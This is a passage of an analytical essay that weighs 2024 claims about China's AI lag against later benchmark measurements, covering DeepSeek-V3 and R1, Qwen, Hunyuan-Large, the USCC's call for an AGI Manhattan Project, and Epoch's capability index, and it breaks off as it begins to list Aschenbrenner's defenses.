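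A claim that China was catching up also needs at least two measurements of the gap, taken at different times. On SuperCLUE's tests in Chinese, the gap narrowed slightly between April and June, but o1-preview widened it in mathematics in September. The claim was therefore better supported in July than in October.

The argument about stakes also assumes that China was trying to reach AGI first, or soon would be. Aschenbrenner thought the Chinese government had not yet started, and later evidence suggests he was right about 2024. Transformer points out that China's main national plan for AI, published after these statements, focuses on spreading AI through industry and doesn't mention AGI. It also notes that the government had not pooled the country's computing power into one effort. Chinese executives such as Liang Wenfeng did want to build AGI, but with much less money. Zhipu raised about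 $2 billion through several years of fundraising and a stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

American calls to win the AI race could give the Chinese government a reason to join it, if it had not already. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher quoted by Transformer, calls the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. The evidence for this is thin, but at a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant told the American analyst Samm Sacks that the new US AI plan, which opened by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

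## The last evidence before DeepSeek-R1, November and December 2024

In mid-November 2024 Eric Schmidt said he had been wrong about how far behind China was, and a commission that advises Congress called for a huge government program to reach AGI first. The best evidence about China's position came out soon afterward. DeepSeek on 20 November and Alibaba on 28 November released models that reasoned at length, like OpenAI's o1-preview, and outscored it in mathematics. On 26 December DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model trained with less than a sixth of the compute estimated for GPT-4. V3 beat the original GPT-4o on most tests.

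### Tencent's Hunyuan-Large

Tencent released Hunyuan-Large in early November. *Hunyuan-Large* (2024) describes a mixture of experts with 389 billion parameters, 52 billion of which are active for each token, and calls it the largest open model of its kind. Each layer has one shared expert and 16 others, and sends each token to only one of the 16. This is closer to the older design of a few large experts than to DeepSeek's design of many small ones.

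About a fifth of the 7 trillion training tokens were synthetic. Tencent had models write questions based on web pages, books and code, then make the questions clearer and harder. Specialized models answered them, and another model filtered out poor answers.

Training the model took 2.2 × 10^24 operations by the usual rule of thumb, or 3.5 × 10^24 by Tencent's own formula for this kind of model, which allows for long texts. That is between a tenth and a sixth of GPT-4's estimated training compute.

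Tencent reported that Hunyuan-Large beat Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and was comparable to Llama 3.1 405B, which was then more than three months old. Qwen2.5 had already reached that level in September, so Hunyuan-Large mainly showed that a third Chinese company could do it. It probably wasn't Tencent's best model, because the company's chatbot had been running on a closed model with a trillion parameters since February.

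### Schmidt changes his mind

In May Schmidt had put the American lead at two or three years. In a later Bloomberg interview about his new book, he said a meeting had convinced him that China was "two to two and a half years behind us", but that he was "now wrong". He said Chinese companies had released rivals to the best American models in the previous couple of weeks, which he had never thought possible. "It looks like they've caught up or they're very close behind," he said. CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition* names the models as Qwen and "Hongyong", evidently Hunyuan. If he meant Hunyuan-Large, the interview took place in November.

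Schmidt also spoke at Harvard on 18 November. According to The Harvard Crimson, he said that the United States was falling behind China, and the newspaper referred to China's "newfound lead". That is a stronger claim than saying China is very close behind, which would still leave America a small lead to protect.

The newspaper does not quote Schmidt saying that China was ahead. The closest quotation is his remark to the moderator, the political scientist Graham Allison, that his next book would need a chapter on "how we screwed up in this area", which the article places just after a point about China's larger supply of electricity. "Falling behind" can also mean losing ground while still leading. The Bloomberg interview is better evidence of what Schmidt thought because it quotes his own estimate.

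The two models he named don't support the claim of a Chinese lead. Tencent's headline comparisons for Hunyuan-Large were with Llama, not with closed models. Qwen2.5 was about level with GPT-4o but behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Alibaba's private English tests. Neither company had yet released anything like o1-preview. "Very close behind" was a fair description of Chinese chatbots at the time, but "caught up" was too strong.

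Schmidt's explanation at Harvard was that China subsidized key industries and had found enough chips. The newspaper reported him as saying that Chinese companies had matched American hardware with chips of their own. But it quoted him saying only that they had managed "to assemble enough chips to pull it off", which could equally mean Nvidia chips bought legally or smuggled. If he did say they had matched American hardware, he was wrong, because Huawei's chips were well behind Nvidia's best in 2024.

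He thought that being first to AGI would matter a great deal, and that even a lead of a few months could grow. In May he had argued against early regulation on the grounds that America was years ahead. By November he no longer believed that, but he still wanted America to win. He also suggested that America and China agree not to let AI systems launch attacks on their own.

Other race advocates still described America as the leader. On 6 November Sam Altman wrote that it was critically important for the United States to maintain "its lead in developing AI with democratic values". *Sam Altman backs Donald Trump to help America defeat China* (Pringle, 2024) reports that he then asked for more power plants, chips and data centers, but he gave no figure for the lead. In January 2025, even Schmidt's own Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) still listed AI among the fields America led.

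### The call for a Manhattan Project

On 19 November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000, published its annual *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon would give the project its highest priority rating, which makes suppliers fill the project's orders first. According to the report, all 12 commissioners approved it and its information was current as of 11 October.

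The evidence is in a chapter on technology, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). It covers the parts of AI separately:

- **Chips:** America led. The chapter cites an estimate that China was about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors.
- **Computing power:** America led, and export controls would help it stay ahead, though Chinese companies could rent restricted chips abroad.
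- **Models:** America "currently leads the world". The chapter cites the *New York Times* for a lag of at least a year and Joe Tsai for one of at least two.
- **Data:** each country had some advantages.

The chapter also cites analysts who thought that by June 2024 Baidu's Ernie Bot and Zhipu's GLM-4 were about as good as GPT-4 by some measures. That supports the idea that China was catching up, though GPT-4 had been released in March 2023.

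The chapter has very little evidence on whether China was trying to reach AGI. It describes the national plan of 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, military uses of AI, heavy spending on chips and data centers, and a 2024 initiative to spread AI through the economy. All of this shows that the government considered AI important, but a country could do all of it without trying to build AGI. The government also required Chinese companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether their chatbots gave politically safe answers, which is an odd burden to impose if it wanted to reach AGI as fast as possible.

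Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, a newsletter article published the same day, called the evidence "threadbare". Commissioner Jacob Helberg had told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". The article found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the 793-page report, all in passages recommending the American program. It compared the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet missile lead that turned out not to exist.

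The newsletter also listed technical mistakes. The Commission wrote about "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and defined AGI both as AI that is at least as good as people and as AI that surpasses the best people at everything. The inconsistent definition matters more, because a program needs a clear test of whether it has reached its goal, but neither mistake has much to do with what China was doing.

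The criticism about evidence is strong, but as the newsletter acknowledged, it doesn't prove that China wasn't racing. A government can change its policy without announcing it, so a public plan from 2017 is weak evidence of its intentions in late 2024. The Commission also received classified briefings and could put what it learned in a classified annex. Outsiders can't judge that material, but nothing in the public chapter supported Helberg's statement.

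The missile-gap comparison is only partly fair. The Commission did not claim that China was ahead, and Chinese models were improving quickly, but the claim about China's goal was unsupported.

Another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, later defended the recommendation without relying on that claim. He told Axios (2025) that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that it was critical for America to get there first. This argument for being first would apply even if China had no AGI program. *Two Loops* (USCC, 2026), a later working paper from the Commission, emphasized a different risk. It argued that China could gain an advantage by using open models throughout its factories and collecting the data they produce, even if controls on training compute succeeded.

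### R1-Lite-Preview and QwQ

DeepSeek released R1-Lite-Preview on 20 November, ten weeks after o1-preview. Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ-32B-Preview on 28 November. *Reasoning Revealed* gives DeepSeek's scores, and Qwen published QwQ's. The GPQA score for o1-preview comes from SiliconFlow's *Introducing QwQ 32B-preview*.

| Test | R1-Lite-Preview | QwQ-32B-Preview | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
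| AIME 2024 (olympiad qualifying exam) | 52.5% | 50.0% | 44.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 91.6% | 90.6% | 85.5% |
| Codeforces (contest rating) | 1,450 | Not given | 1,428 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | Below o1-preview | 65.2% | 72.3% |

The 44.6% for o1-preview is for single attempts, unlike the 56.7% that OpenAI advertised. QwQ's MATH score is for a subset of 500 questions.

Both Chinese models were better than o1-preview at mathematics and worse at science. In programming, R1-Lite-Preview and o1-preview were 22 points apart on Codeforces, a difference that means very little, but R1-Lite-Preview did worse on LiveCodeBench, where QwQ scored 50.0%. R1-Lite-Preview also trailed o1-preview on logic puzzles.

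DeepSeek had reproduced o1's scores and also the main discovery behind o1, that a model does better when it reasons for longer. R1-Lite-Preview's score on AIME rose from 21% with fewer than 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 66.7% with more than 100,000.

Outsiders could check little of this at first. Maginative (2024) noted that DeepSeek had published no detailed results or description of the training, and that people could use the model only on DeepSeek's website, for up to 50 messages a day. That was enough to try all 30 AIME problems once, but chance alone could easily shift the score from a single attempt by nine points, more than the difference between R1-Lite-Preview and o1-preview. DeepSeek promised in its announcement to release open models later.

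QwQ was easier to test because Alibaba let anyone download it. Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, noted that one version was a 20-gigabyte download, small enough to run on a powerful personal computer. Qwen's *QwQ-32B-Preview* warns that the model sometimes switched languages unexpectedly, reasoned in circles without reaching an answer, and was weaker at common sense.

These releases were the best evidence so far that Chinese laboratories could follow a new American idea quickly. OpenAI hid o1-preview's reasoning, so the laboratories could not simply train on it. They also did not need a very large model. QwQ has 32.5 billion parameters and started from a version of Qwen2.5. According to *DeepSeek Takes On OpenAI, Robots Fold Laundry, Amazon and Anthropic Expand Partnership*, R1-Lite-Preview used a smaller base model than DeepSeek-V2.5, which has 236 billion parameters. A chip shortage therefore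 hindered this advance less than it hindered training larger models.

Leopold Aschenbrenner had predicted in June that secret work on reinforcement learning would put a few American laboratories well ahead. In this case, secrecy gave OpenAI a lead of about ten weeks in mathematics. But Chinese laboratories were helped by knowing that the approach worked, and Zhao Hejuan had said they depended on this kind of help. They had also matched only the preview of o1. The full version, which scored 74% on AIME, came out on 5 December.

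The American reaction was small. *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, a forum post from the day DeepSeek announced its model, was written by someone who admitted to not really knowing the company. The writer had thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind, and now did not know what to think.

### How DeepSeek-V3 works

V3 is a larger version of V2 with the same two main features, many small experts and latent attention.

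| | DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 236 billion | 671 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 21 billion | 37 billion |
| Experts per layer | 2 shared, 160 others | 1 shared, 256 others |
| Experts selected per token | 6 | 8 |
| Training text | 8.1 trillion tokens | 14.8 trillion tokens |
| Training compute | about 1.0 × 10^24 | about 3.3 × 10^24 |

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes four main changes. The first is a new way to spread tokens evenly across the experts. V2 used a penalty during training, but too strong a penalty can make the model worse. V3 instead adds a small number to each expert's score when choosing which experts to use. After each training step, the program lowers that number for experts that received too many tokens and raises it for those that received too few. The adjustment affects only the choice of experts, not how much weight each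 expert's output gets. V3 keeps a very weak penalty as a safeguard.

During training, V3 also learns to predict the next two tokens instead of only the next one. In a trial on a model about the size of V2, this raised the score on a test of writing short programs from 44.5% to 53.7%, but slightly lowered the score on the MMLU exam. DeepSeek can remove the part that predicts the second token once training ends, so running the model takes no extra computation.

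The third change is to do most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. But 8 bits cover a narrow range, so one unusually large value can spoil the precision of all the others. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, often of 128, so that an outlier would affect only its own group. It also moved running totals to a more precise format at regular intervals. In trials of up to about a trillion tokens, the model's prediction error stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit version's.

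The last change dealt with the H800s' slow connections, which would have made the chips spend about as much time exchanging data as computing. DeepSeek wrote a schedule that lets a chip process one batch of text while data for another is being transferred. It also limited each token to experts on at most four servers, because links inside a server were about three times as fast as those between servers. These measures removed most of the handicap that the 2022 export rule had imposed on the H800.

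These were engineering improvements more than new ideas. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that Google had used a mixture of experts in 2020 and that DeepSeek had published its own version in January 2024. It concludes that V3's architecture was not "an out-of-the-blue breakthrough", though it adds that this is easier to see in hindsight.

### The $5.576 million figure

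DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, so 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days. DeepSeek estimated the cost by multiplying the chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
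| Training to follow instructions and reason | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The number of hours is plausible. At their rated speed for 16-bit numbers, the chips could have performed 9.5 × 10^24 operations during the main training. V3 needed about 3.3 × 10^24, or 35% of that, which is a little below the 40% assumed earlier for a well-run cluster. The price is also reasonable, since renting a server with eight H800s in China had cost about $15 an hour in May, or $1.88 per chip.

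DeepSeek says that the total leaves out:

- earlier research
- test runs to compare architectures
- test runs to compare algorithms
- test runs to compare training data

Some of this can be estimated. The paper describes six test runs on models about the size of V2, using roughly 4.2 trillion training tokens in total. By the usual rule of thumb, these runs took about a sixth as much compute as V3's main training, which would cost about $0.9 million at the same price. Presumably DeepSeek also ran many trials that it didn't describe.

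The calculation leaves out salaries. The last stage also used answers from an internal R1 model, and 5,000 hours seems far too little to include training that model. The $5.576 million is therefore a good estimate of the cost of repeating the final run, but it isn't what DeepSeek spent to develop V3. Comparing it with an American company's total spending on AI would be misleading.

V3's low compute was also close to the general trend. At the threefold yearly improvement used in the comparison for V2, matching GPT-4 in December 2024 would have taken about a thirteenth of GPT-4's compute. V3 used about twice that amount and was better than GPT-4. Its efficiency stands out more in comparison with Llama 3.1 405B, also from 2024, which used at least nine times as much compute as V3 and did worse on most tests.

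### V3 against GPT-4o and Claude

DeepSeek compared V3 with the May version of GPT-4o and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It ran all the tests itself.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 88.5 | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 |
| SimpleQA (facts, in English) | 24.9 | 38.2 | 28.4 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (facts, in Chinese) | 64.8 | 59.3 | 51.3 |
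| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 40.5 | 33.4 | 36.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software projects) | 42.0 | 38.8 | 50.8 |
| AIME 2024 (olympiad qualifying exam) | 39.2 | 9.3 | 16.0 |

V3 beat GPT-4o on 20 of the 22 tests and Claude on 16. But the version of GPT-4o was seven months old, and Claude won two informative tests of difficult work, one in graduate-level science and the other in repairing real software. V3 did best in mathematics, partly because it had learned from R1's answers. When DeepSeek gave V2.5 the same kind of training, the model's score on 500 MATH questions rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, and its answers became twice as long.

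R1-Lite-Preview, released a month earlier, scored higher than V3 on AIME. V3 answered questions without long reasoning, so it competed more with GPT-4o than with o1.

### On 31 December 2024

By the end of the year, someone who had followed these releases could have worked out how far released Chinese models lagged behind released American ones on several tests. The table shows these lags, calculated with Epoch AI's method. A figure is a minimum where an earlier American model might also have scored higher than the Chinese one.

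| Test | Best Chinese model | Better American model | Lag on 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview, 52.5% | o1, 5 December | under 4 weeks |
| SWE-bench Verified | V3, 42.0% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22 October | at least 10 weeks |
| GPQA | QwQ, 65.2% | o1-preview, 12 September | about 3½ months |
| SimpleQA | V3, 24.9% | GPT-4o, 13 May | at least 7½ months |

Most of these scores were reported by the developers themselves, and the AIME questions had been public since early in the year, so the actual lags may have been somewhat longer. OpenAI had also announced o3, with much better results than o1, but had not released it. Even so, a two-year lag in released models was no longer believable. The evidence also didn't show that China was ahead overall.

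Much less was publicly known about the Chinese government's intentions. DeepSeek openly said it wanted to build AGI, but it was a private company whose main published training run used a few thousand chips. No public evidence showed a state program with the same goal.

DeepSeek had also made public most of what people needed to predict its next release. It had promised an open reasoning model, had mentioned an internal model called R1 in its December paper, and now had a much stronger base model than the one behind R1-Lite-Preview. Many people were still surprised when it released R1 three weeks later.

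## How the 2024 claims compare with later measurements

DeepSeek-R1 nearly matched OpenAI's o1 in January 2025. Researchers have since put most of the important models of 2024 on common scales, which makes it possible to check that year's claims about China. By the most detailed of these measurements, the best Chinese model was about 14 months behind in May 2024 and about four months behind by the end of the year. Estimates from 2026 vary widely, but most show a lag at least that long.

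### DeepSeek-R1 and o1

R1 is an open-weight model made by further training V3 to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4.0 × 10^24 operations, including the 3.4 × 10^24 used to train V3, so the extra training added about a sixth. R1 scores 139.3 on Epoch's index, four points above o1-preview and three below o1, which OpenAI had released six and a half weeks before R1. At the time, the top American score was rising by three points about every two and a half months.

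R1 drew far more attention than V3 had. Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value the following week, which Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) describes as the largest loss of its kind in American history. But much of the progress that investors reacted to had been public since V3 came out in December. R1 is only about three points above V3 on the index.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

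Different models have taken different tests, so a plain average of their scores would be misleading. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this with item response theory, a method from exam design. As scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains, the index gives each model a capability and each test a difficulty and a slope. The difficulty is the capability at which a model would score 50%, and the slope is how sharply scores rise with capability. For a model of capability c and a test with difficulty d and slope s, the predicted score is

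1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

and Epoch looks for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 150.

On a hypothetical test with a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 would score 50% and one with a capability of 140 would score 73%. On an easier test, with a difficulty of 100 and the same slope, they would score 95% and 98%. The same ten-point gap in capability therefore produces a difference of 23 percentage points on the harder test but only 3 on the easier one.

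To measure the gap in months, Epoch lists the models that were the best from their country when they came out. It drops the first model on each list, because the data start in 2023 and the earliest entries were probably not the best in existence. For each day, it then compares the best Chinese score with past American scores, treating models within one point of each other as level. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the Chinese lag averaged seven months and stayed between four and 14 months. Every model at the frontier was American.

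Two models rarely have exactly the same score, so a Chinese model's lag can be counted either from the release of the American model it has matched or from the release of the next American model, which it has not matched. When DeepSeek-V3 came out, it had matched o1-preview, released in September 2024, but not o1, released in early December, so its lag was either three and a half months or three weeks. scaling01 reports both figures as the ends of a range. Epoch's written rule seems to describe the later date, but its minimum of four months makes sense only with something like the earlier one. The lag of under four weeks on the AIME exam at the end of 2024 was counted from the later date, which is partly why it was so short.

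### Four pairs of models

This table counts from the earlier date, the release of the matched model. The ranges in parentheses are Epoch's margins of uncertainty.

| Chinese model | Score | American model | Score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 125.5 (118.2–128.3) | GPT-4, March 2023 | 125.8 (118.6–130.4) | 14 months |
| Qwen2.5-72B, September 2024 | 129.3 (122.1–131.4) | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 128.5 (122.6–130.9) | 4 months |
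| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 136.5 (132.4–138.3) | o1-preview, September 2024 | 135.3 (130.1–138.5) | 3½ months |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 139.3 (136.9–141.2) | o1, December 2024 | 142.3 (140.0–143.9) | Not yet matched |

Comparing R1 with o1-preview instead gives a lag of just over four months. The first Chinese model to come within a point of o1 was an updated R1, which DeepSeek released in late May 2025, almost six months after o1.

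The 14-month lag in the first row depends on counting scores within a point of each other as tied, because V2 scored 0.2 points below GPT-4. Without that rule, the first Chinese model in the data to pass GPT-4 is Qwen2.5-72B, and the lag is 18 months. V2 also compared less favorably with GPT-4 on MMLU than the tie suggests.

The ranges are wide compared with the differences between models. At the top of its range, V2 would have matched GPT-4o, which came out a week later, and there would have been no lag behind OpenAI. At the bottom, it would have been only slightly better than GPT-3.5. Both extremes are unlikely, and errors in two models' scores may partly cancel out if they come from the same tests. Epoch's figures have also changed over time. Its separate entry for V2 gives it the same score as Llama 3 70B, but the data used to calculate the lag put Llama six points lower, with a range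 from 88 to 125.

The choice of American model can matter even more. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 132.3, well above GPT-4o, and no Chinese model in the data matched it before V3 in December 2024. The score covers two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, from May and September 2024. China's lag in December was seven months counting from the May version and three from the September one. Counting from Google's announcement of the model in February gives ten months, but the score doesn't cover a version that early.

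V3's score has the same problem, because it covers both the December version and an update from March 2025. If the December version was noticeably weaker, DeepSeek may not have matched o1-preview, which OpenAI had released six months before the update, until the update came out.

None of these choices gives a lag of two years, but they make it unwise to say that the lag at the end of 2024 was four months rather than three or six.

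### Public and private tests

Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 also found that the gap had closed quickly. According to Axios' *U.S.'s AI lead over China rapidly shrinking* (2025), Chinese models had nearly caught up with US models on two major benchmarks, after trailing by double-digit percentages a year earlier. The Index concluded that "no one has a clear lead".

This trend is in the same direction as Epoch's, but near parity on two tests is weak evidence that neither country was ahead, because two models can score almost the same on an easy test while differing greatly in capability, as in the invented example. The Index's count of notable models fell to 40 for the United States and stayed at 15 for China, though this count is little evidence of who leads.

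A 2026 analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, tests whether the measured lag between closed and open-weight models depends on whether the benchmark questions are public. It compares the models on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. For each benchmark, it sets a series of thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold and an open-weight model doing so. For example, o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The analysis uses about 110 such measurements.

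The measured lag for 2026 was four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. On both, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and had grown since. Including only open Chinese models gives nearly the same results back to July 2024, but a notably longer lag before that. This fits Epoch's finding that Chinese models were furthest behind in spring 2024.

The most natural explanation for the difference is that developers of open models train toward public tests, or fail to remove all the test questions from their training data. But some of the private results probably exaggerate the lag:

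- OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and has access to most of them.
- Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and faulty software there can lower the scores.
- Closed models may get more attempts at a threshold because testers run more of them, and the first to cross is often a lucky one.

The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, decide which measurements were good enough to include, though they reviewed its decisions and overruled some. The private figure is still the better guide to how models do on unfamiliar work. The researchers suspect that the lag on real tasks is even longer, but they call this speculation.

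If private tests had shown the same pattern in 2024, Chinese models at the end of that year would have trailed by more than Epoch's four months. Epoch's index mixes public and private tests, so the lag on questions nobody had seen could have been six months or more, though still far short of two years.

### Whether the gap kept closing

In May 2025, Recorded Future estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind and that the lag was shrinking. It relied partly on rankings built from users' votes, which tend to show small gaps. Epoch AI's data for the rest of the year do not support the claim that the lag was shrinking. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and by December no Chinese model had passed it. Epoch later revised its scores, but even in the revised data, Chinese models took seven and a half months to match o3, with DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December, scoring within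 a point of it.

For 2026, the estimates range from a little over one month to 18.

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, April | V4 Pro, on tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| CAISI, April | V4 Pro, on tests CAISI chose | About 8 months |
| Lohn, April | Chinese models in general, with no calculation | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, from January | Best open-weight and closed models, on the ECI | 4 months on average |
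| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight and closed models, on public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight and closed models, on private tests | 8–10 months |
| scaling01, July | Kimi K3, on the ECI | 4.4–5.3 months |
| scaling01, July | Kimi K3, on Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Liang Wenfeng, in leaked minutes, July | DeepSeek and the leading American companies | 12–18 months |

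Lohn, the CSET researcher named in the table, gave the estimate to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026). In 2024, the commission had called for a Manhattan Project for AGI.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests, as with DeepSeek's and CAISI's figures for V4 Pro. Another example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and that none was a serious test of mathematics. On FrontierMath, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

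The two results for K3 from scaling01 differ for a similar reason. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, gives 58% of the weight in its index to agent tasks and short coding problems and, unlike the ECI, does not adjust for how hard each test is. The ECI is the better measure of general ability, though someone choosing a model for everyday programming might reasonably prefer the Artificial Analysis index.

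Scores can also depend on who runs the test. A reader of *How far behind are open models?* pointed out that CAISI got 63% for Claude Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, while the official result was about 69%. CAISI got 46% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 17 points behind Claude. Comparing that score with Claude's official result would widen the gap to about 23 points.

Liang's estimate, from the unconfirmed minutes, is the outlier. He may have been comparing his company's work with American laboratories' unreleased work. As a founder raising money for chips, he also had a reason to stress how far behind his company was.

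On the ECI alone, the lag fell sharply in 2024, to three and a half to four months around the end of the year. In 2026 it was about the same or slightly longer, at four to five months. The gap in points widened. R1 was three points behind o1 in January 2025, while the best open-weight models of 2026 were eight points behind the frontier on average, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Eight points in four months is a pace of 24 points a year, compared with the 14 that Epoch measured for the period since September 2024. The frontier seems to have sped up, so a four-month lag now means a bigger difference in ability.

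The lag also varies from model to model, which an average doesn't show. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6, between GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which were then eight and five months old.

These figures cover only released models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview, a model it did not sell to the public. Its estimated ECI score is 161, about five points above K3's. By scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models would reach that level in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. scaling01 suspects K3 looked so close partly because American laboratories were holding back their best models. That is plausible, though Chinese companies may hold models back too.

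### Distillation as an explanation

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all accused Chinese developers of distillation, or training on American models' outputs, according to Lohn. If the accusations are true, one would expect a lag of several months, because developers can't copy a model before it exists. The accusers have a commercial interest, since cheap Chinese models compete with theirs. But Recorded Future also cites evidence that Chinese companies got around foreign companies' terms of service to carry out distillation.

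It is much harder to say how much distillation helped. scaling01 looked for a period when Chinese progress sped up unnaturally. On Artificial Analysis's index, two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), began to improve faster than the American laboratories between August and October 2025, despite having less computing power and data. scaling01 doesn't treat this as proof and offers other explanations. Following is easier because the leader has shown which direction works. The index also tests skills that companies can easily train for, and the two companies were the fastest-growing in China, so they may have been lucky.

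Distillation is a poor explanation for how quickly the lag shrank in 2024. It fell from 14 months to about four between May and December, long before the change that scaling01 found. DeepSeek also overtook o1-preview in mathematics within ten weeks of its release. Training on American models' answers may have made Chinese chatbots better at ordinary requests, but it doesn't explain the mathematics result, because OpenAI had hidden o1-preview's reasoning.

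Distillation is more likely to have mattered for the models of 2025 and 2026. Mythos Preview could have provided a test of this, because Chinese companies had no ordinary access to it. To match it, they would have had to build a comparable model without distillation or steal it. But about two months later Anthropic released Fable 5, which scores almost the same, and anyone could then train on its answers.

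A Chinese company that can copy a good model through distillation can sell it, use it in factories or give it to an army, so the lag in what China can use is short whether its companies copy models or develop their own. But a laboratory that depends on a rival's answers can't overtake that rival by copying, because it has nothing left to copy once it draws level. Zhao Hejuan made much the same distinction in May 2024, before there was much evidence of copying.

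### The claims of 2024, scored

| Claim | Who made it | Later measurement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| China was years behind | Raimondo, Tsai, and Schmidt in May | 14 months in May 2024, the longest lag Epoch found | Wrong for released models |
| China was close behind or catching up fast | Andreessen Horowitz in August, Schmidt in November | A match for GPT-4o in September, and a lag of about four months by December | Early in August, right by November |
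| China could overtake the United States | Aschenbrenner, Altman | Every frontier model through 2025 was American | Has not happened, but had no deadline |
| China was already ahead | Schmidt in November, according to The Harvard Crimson | No measurement supports it | Wrong |

The estimates of two or three years were too high by about a year or more. The lag was 21 months if counted from the end of GPT-4's training in August 2022 to the release of DeepSeek-V2. But nobody who gave these estimates mentioned counting that way, and DeepSeek-V2 would also have to be dated from the end of its training, which came before its release. Two years was also wrong as a forecast of how long China would need to match GPT-4, even by the stricter count of 18 months.

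When Andreessen Horowitz wrote its letter in August, the best Chinese models scored on the index were still at the level of GPT-4, which was 17 months old, while American companies had released GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Qwen2.5-72B matched GPT-4o seven weeks after the letter. The firm was right about the direction, but it had too little evidence to show it. Kai-Fu Lee's October estimate of five months holds up better than any other from that year. It is within about a month of Epoch's figure for the same period, although his own model has no score on the index.

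Chinese companies did overtake American ones in one area, open-weight models, as Lohn told the Commission. This doesn't make Altman and Aschenbrenner right, because they were worried about the most capable models of any kind, but it is a bigger change than most people expected in 2024. Whether Chinese models will also overtake at the frontier depends on which index's trend one extends. In scaling01's projection, they pass American models in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index but never on the ECI.

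Zhao thought China might need two or three years to match GPT-5 once OpenAI released it. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a score of 150.0, and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 eight months later, in April 2026.

Some advocates, such as OpenAI in its letter on SB 1047, did not estimate the size of the gap, so they gave no figure to compare with later measurements.

### Aschenbrenner on open models

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the most specific forecasts of any race advocate, and his description of Chinese AI at the time was accurate. In June 2024, he put Yi-Large 14 months behind GPT-4. Epoch later found the same lag for DeepSeek-V2, which came out in the same month as Yi-Large.

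Aschenbrenner's forecast about open models has done worse. In *Situational Awareness*, he expected "far more divergence" within a couple of years, both between countries and between closed and open models. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (Edison, 2026) grades this forecast as the essay's one clear miss, and puts DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max three to six months behind the best closed models, at a fraction of the price. *How did Leopold do?* (Harris, 2026) similarly concludes that Aschenbrenner foresaw neither independent Chinese innovation nor strong open models. Both evaluations relied on Claude for much of the research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

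Aschenbrenner has had three main defenses:

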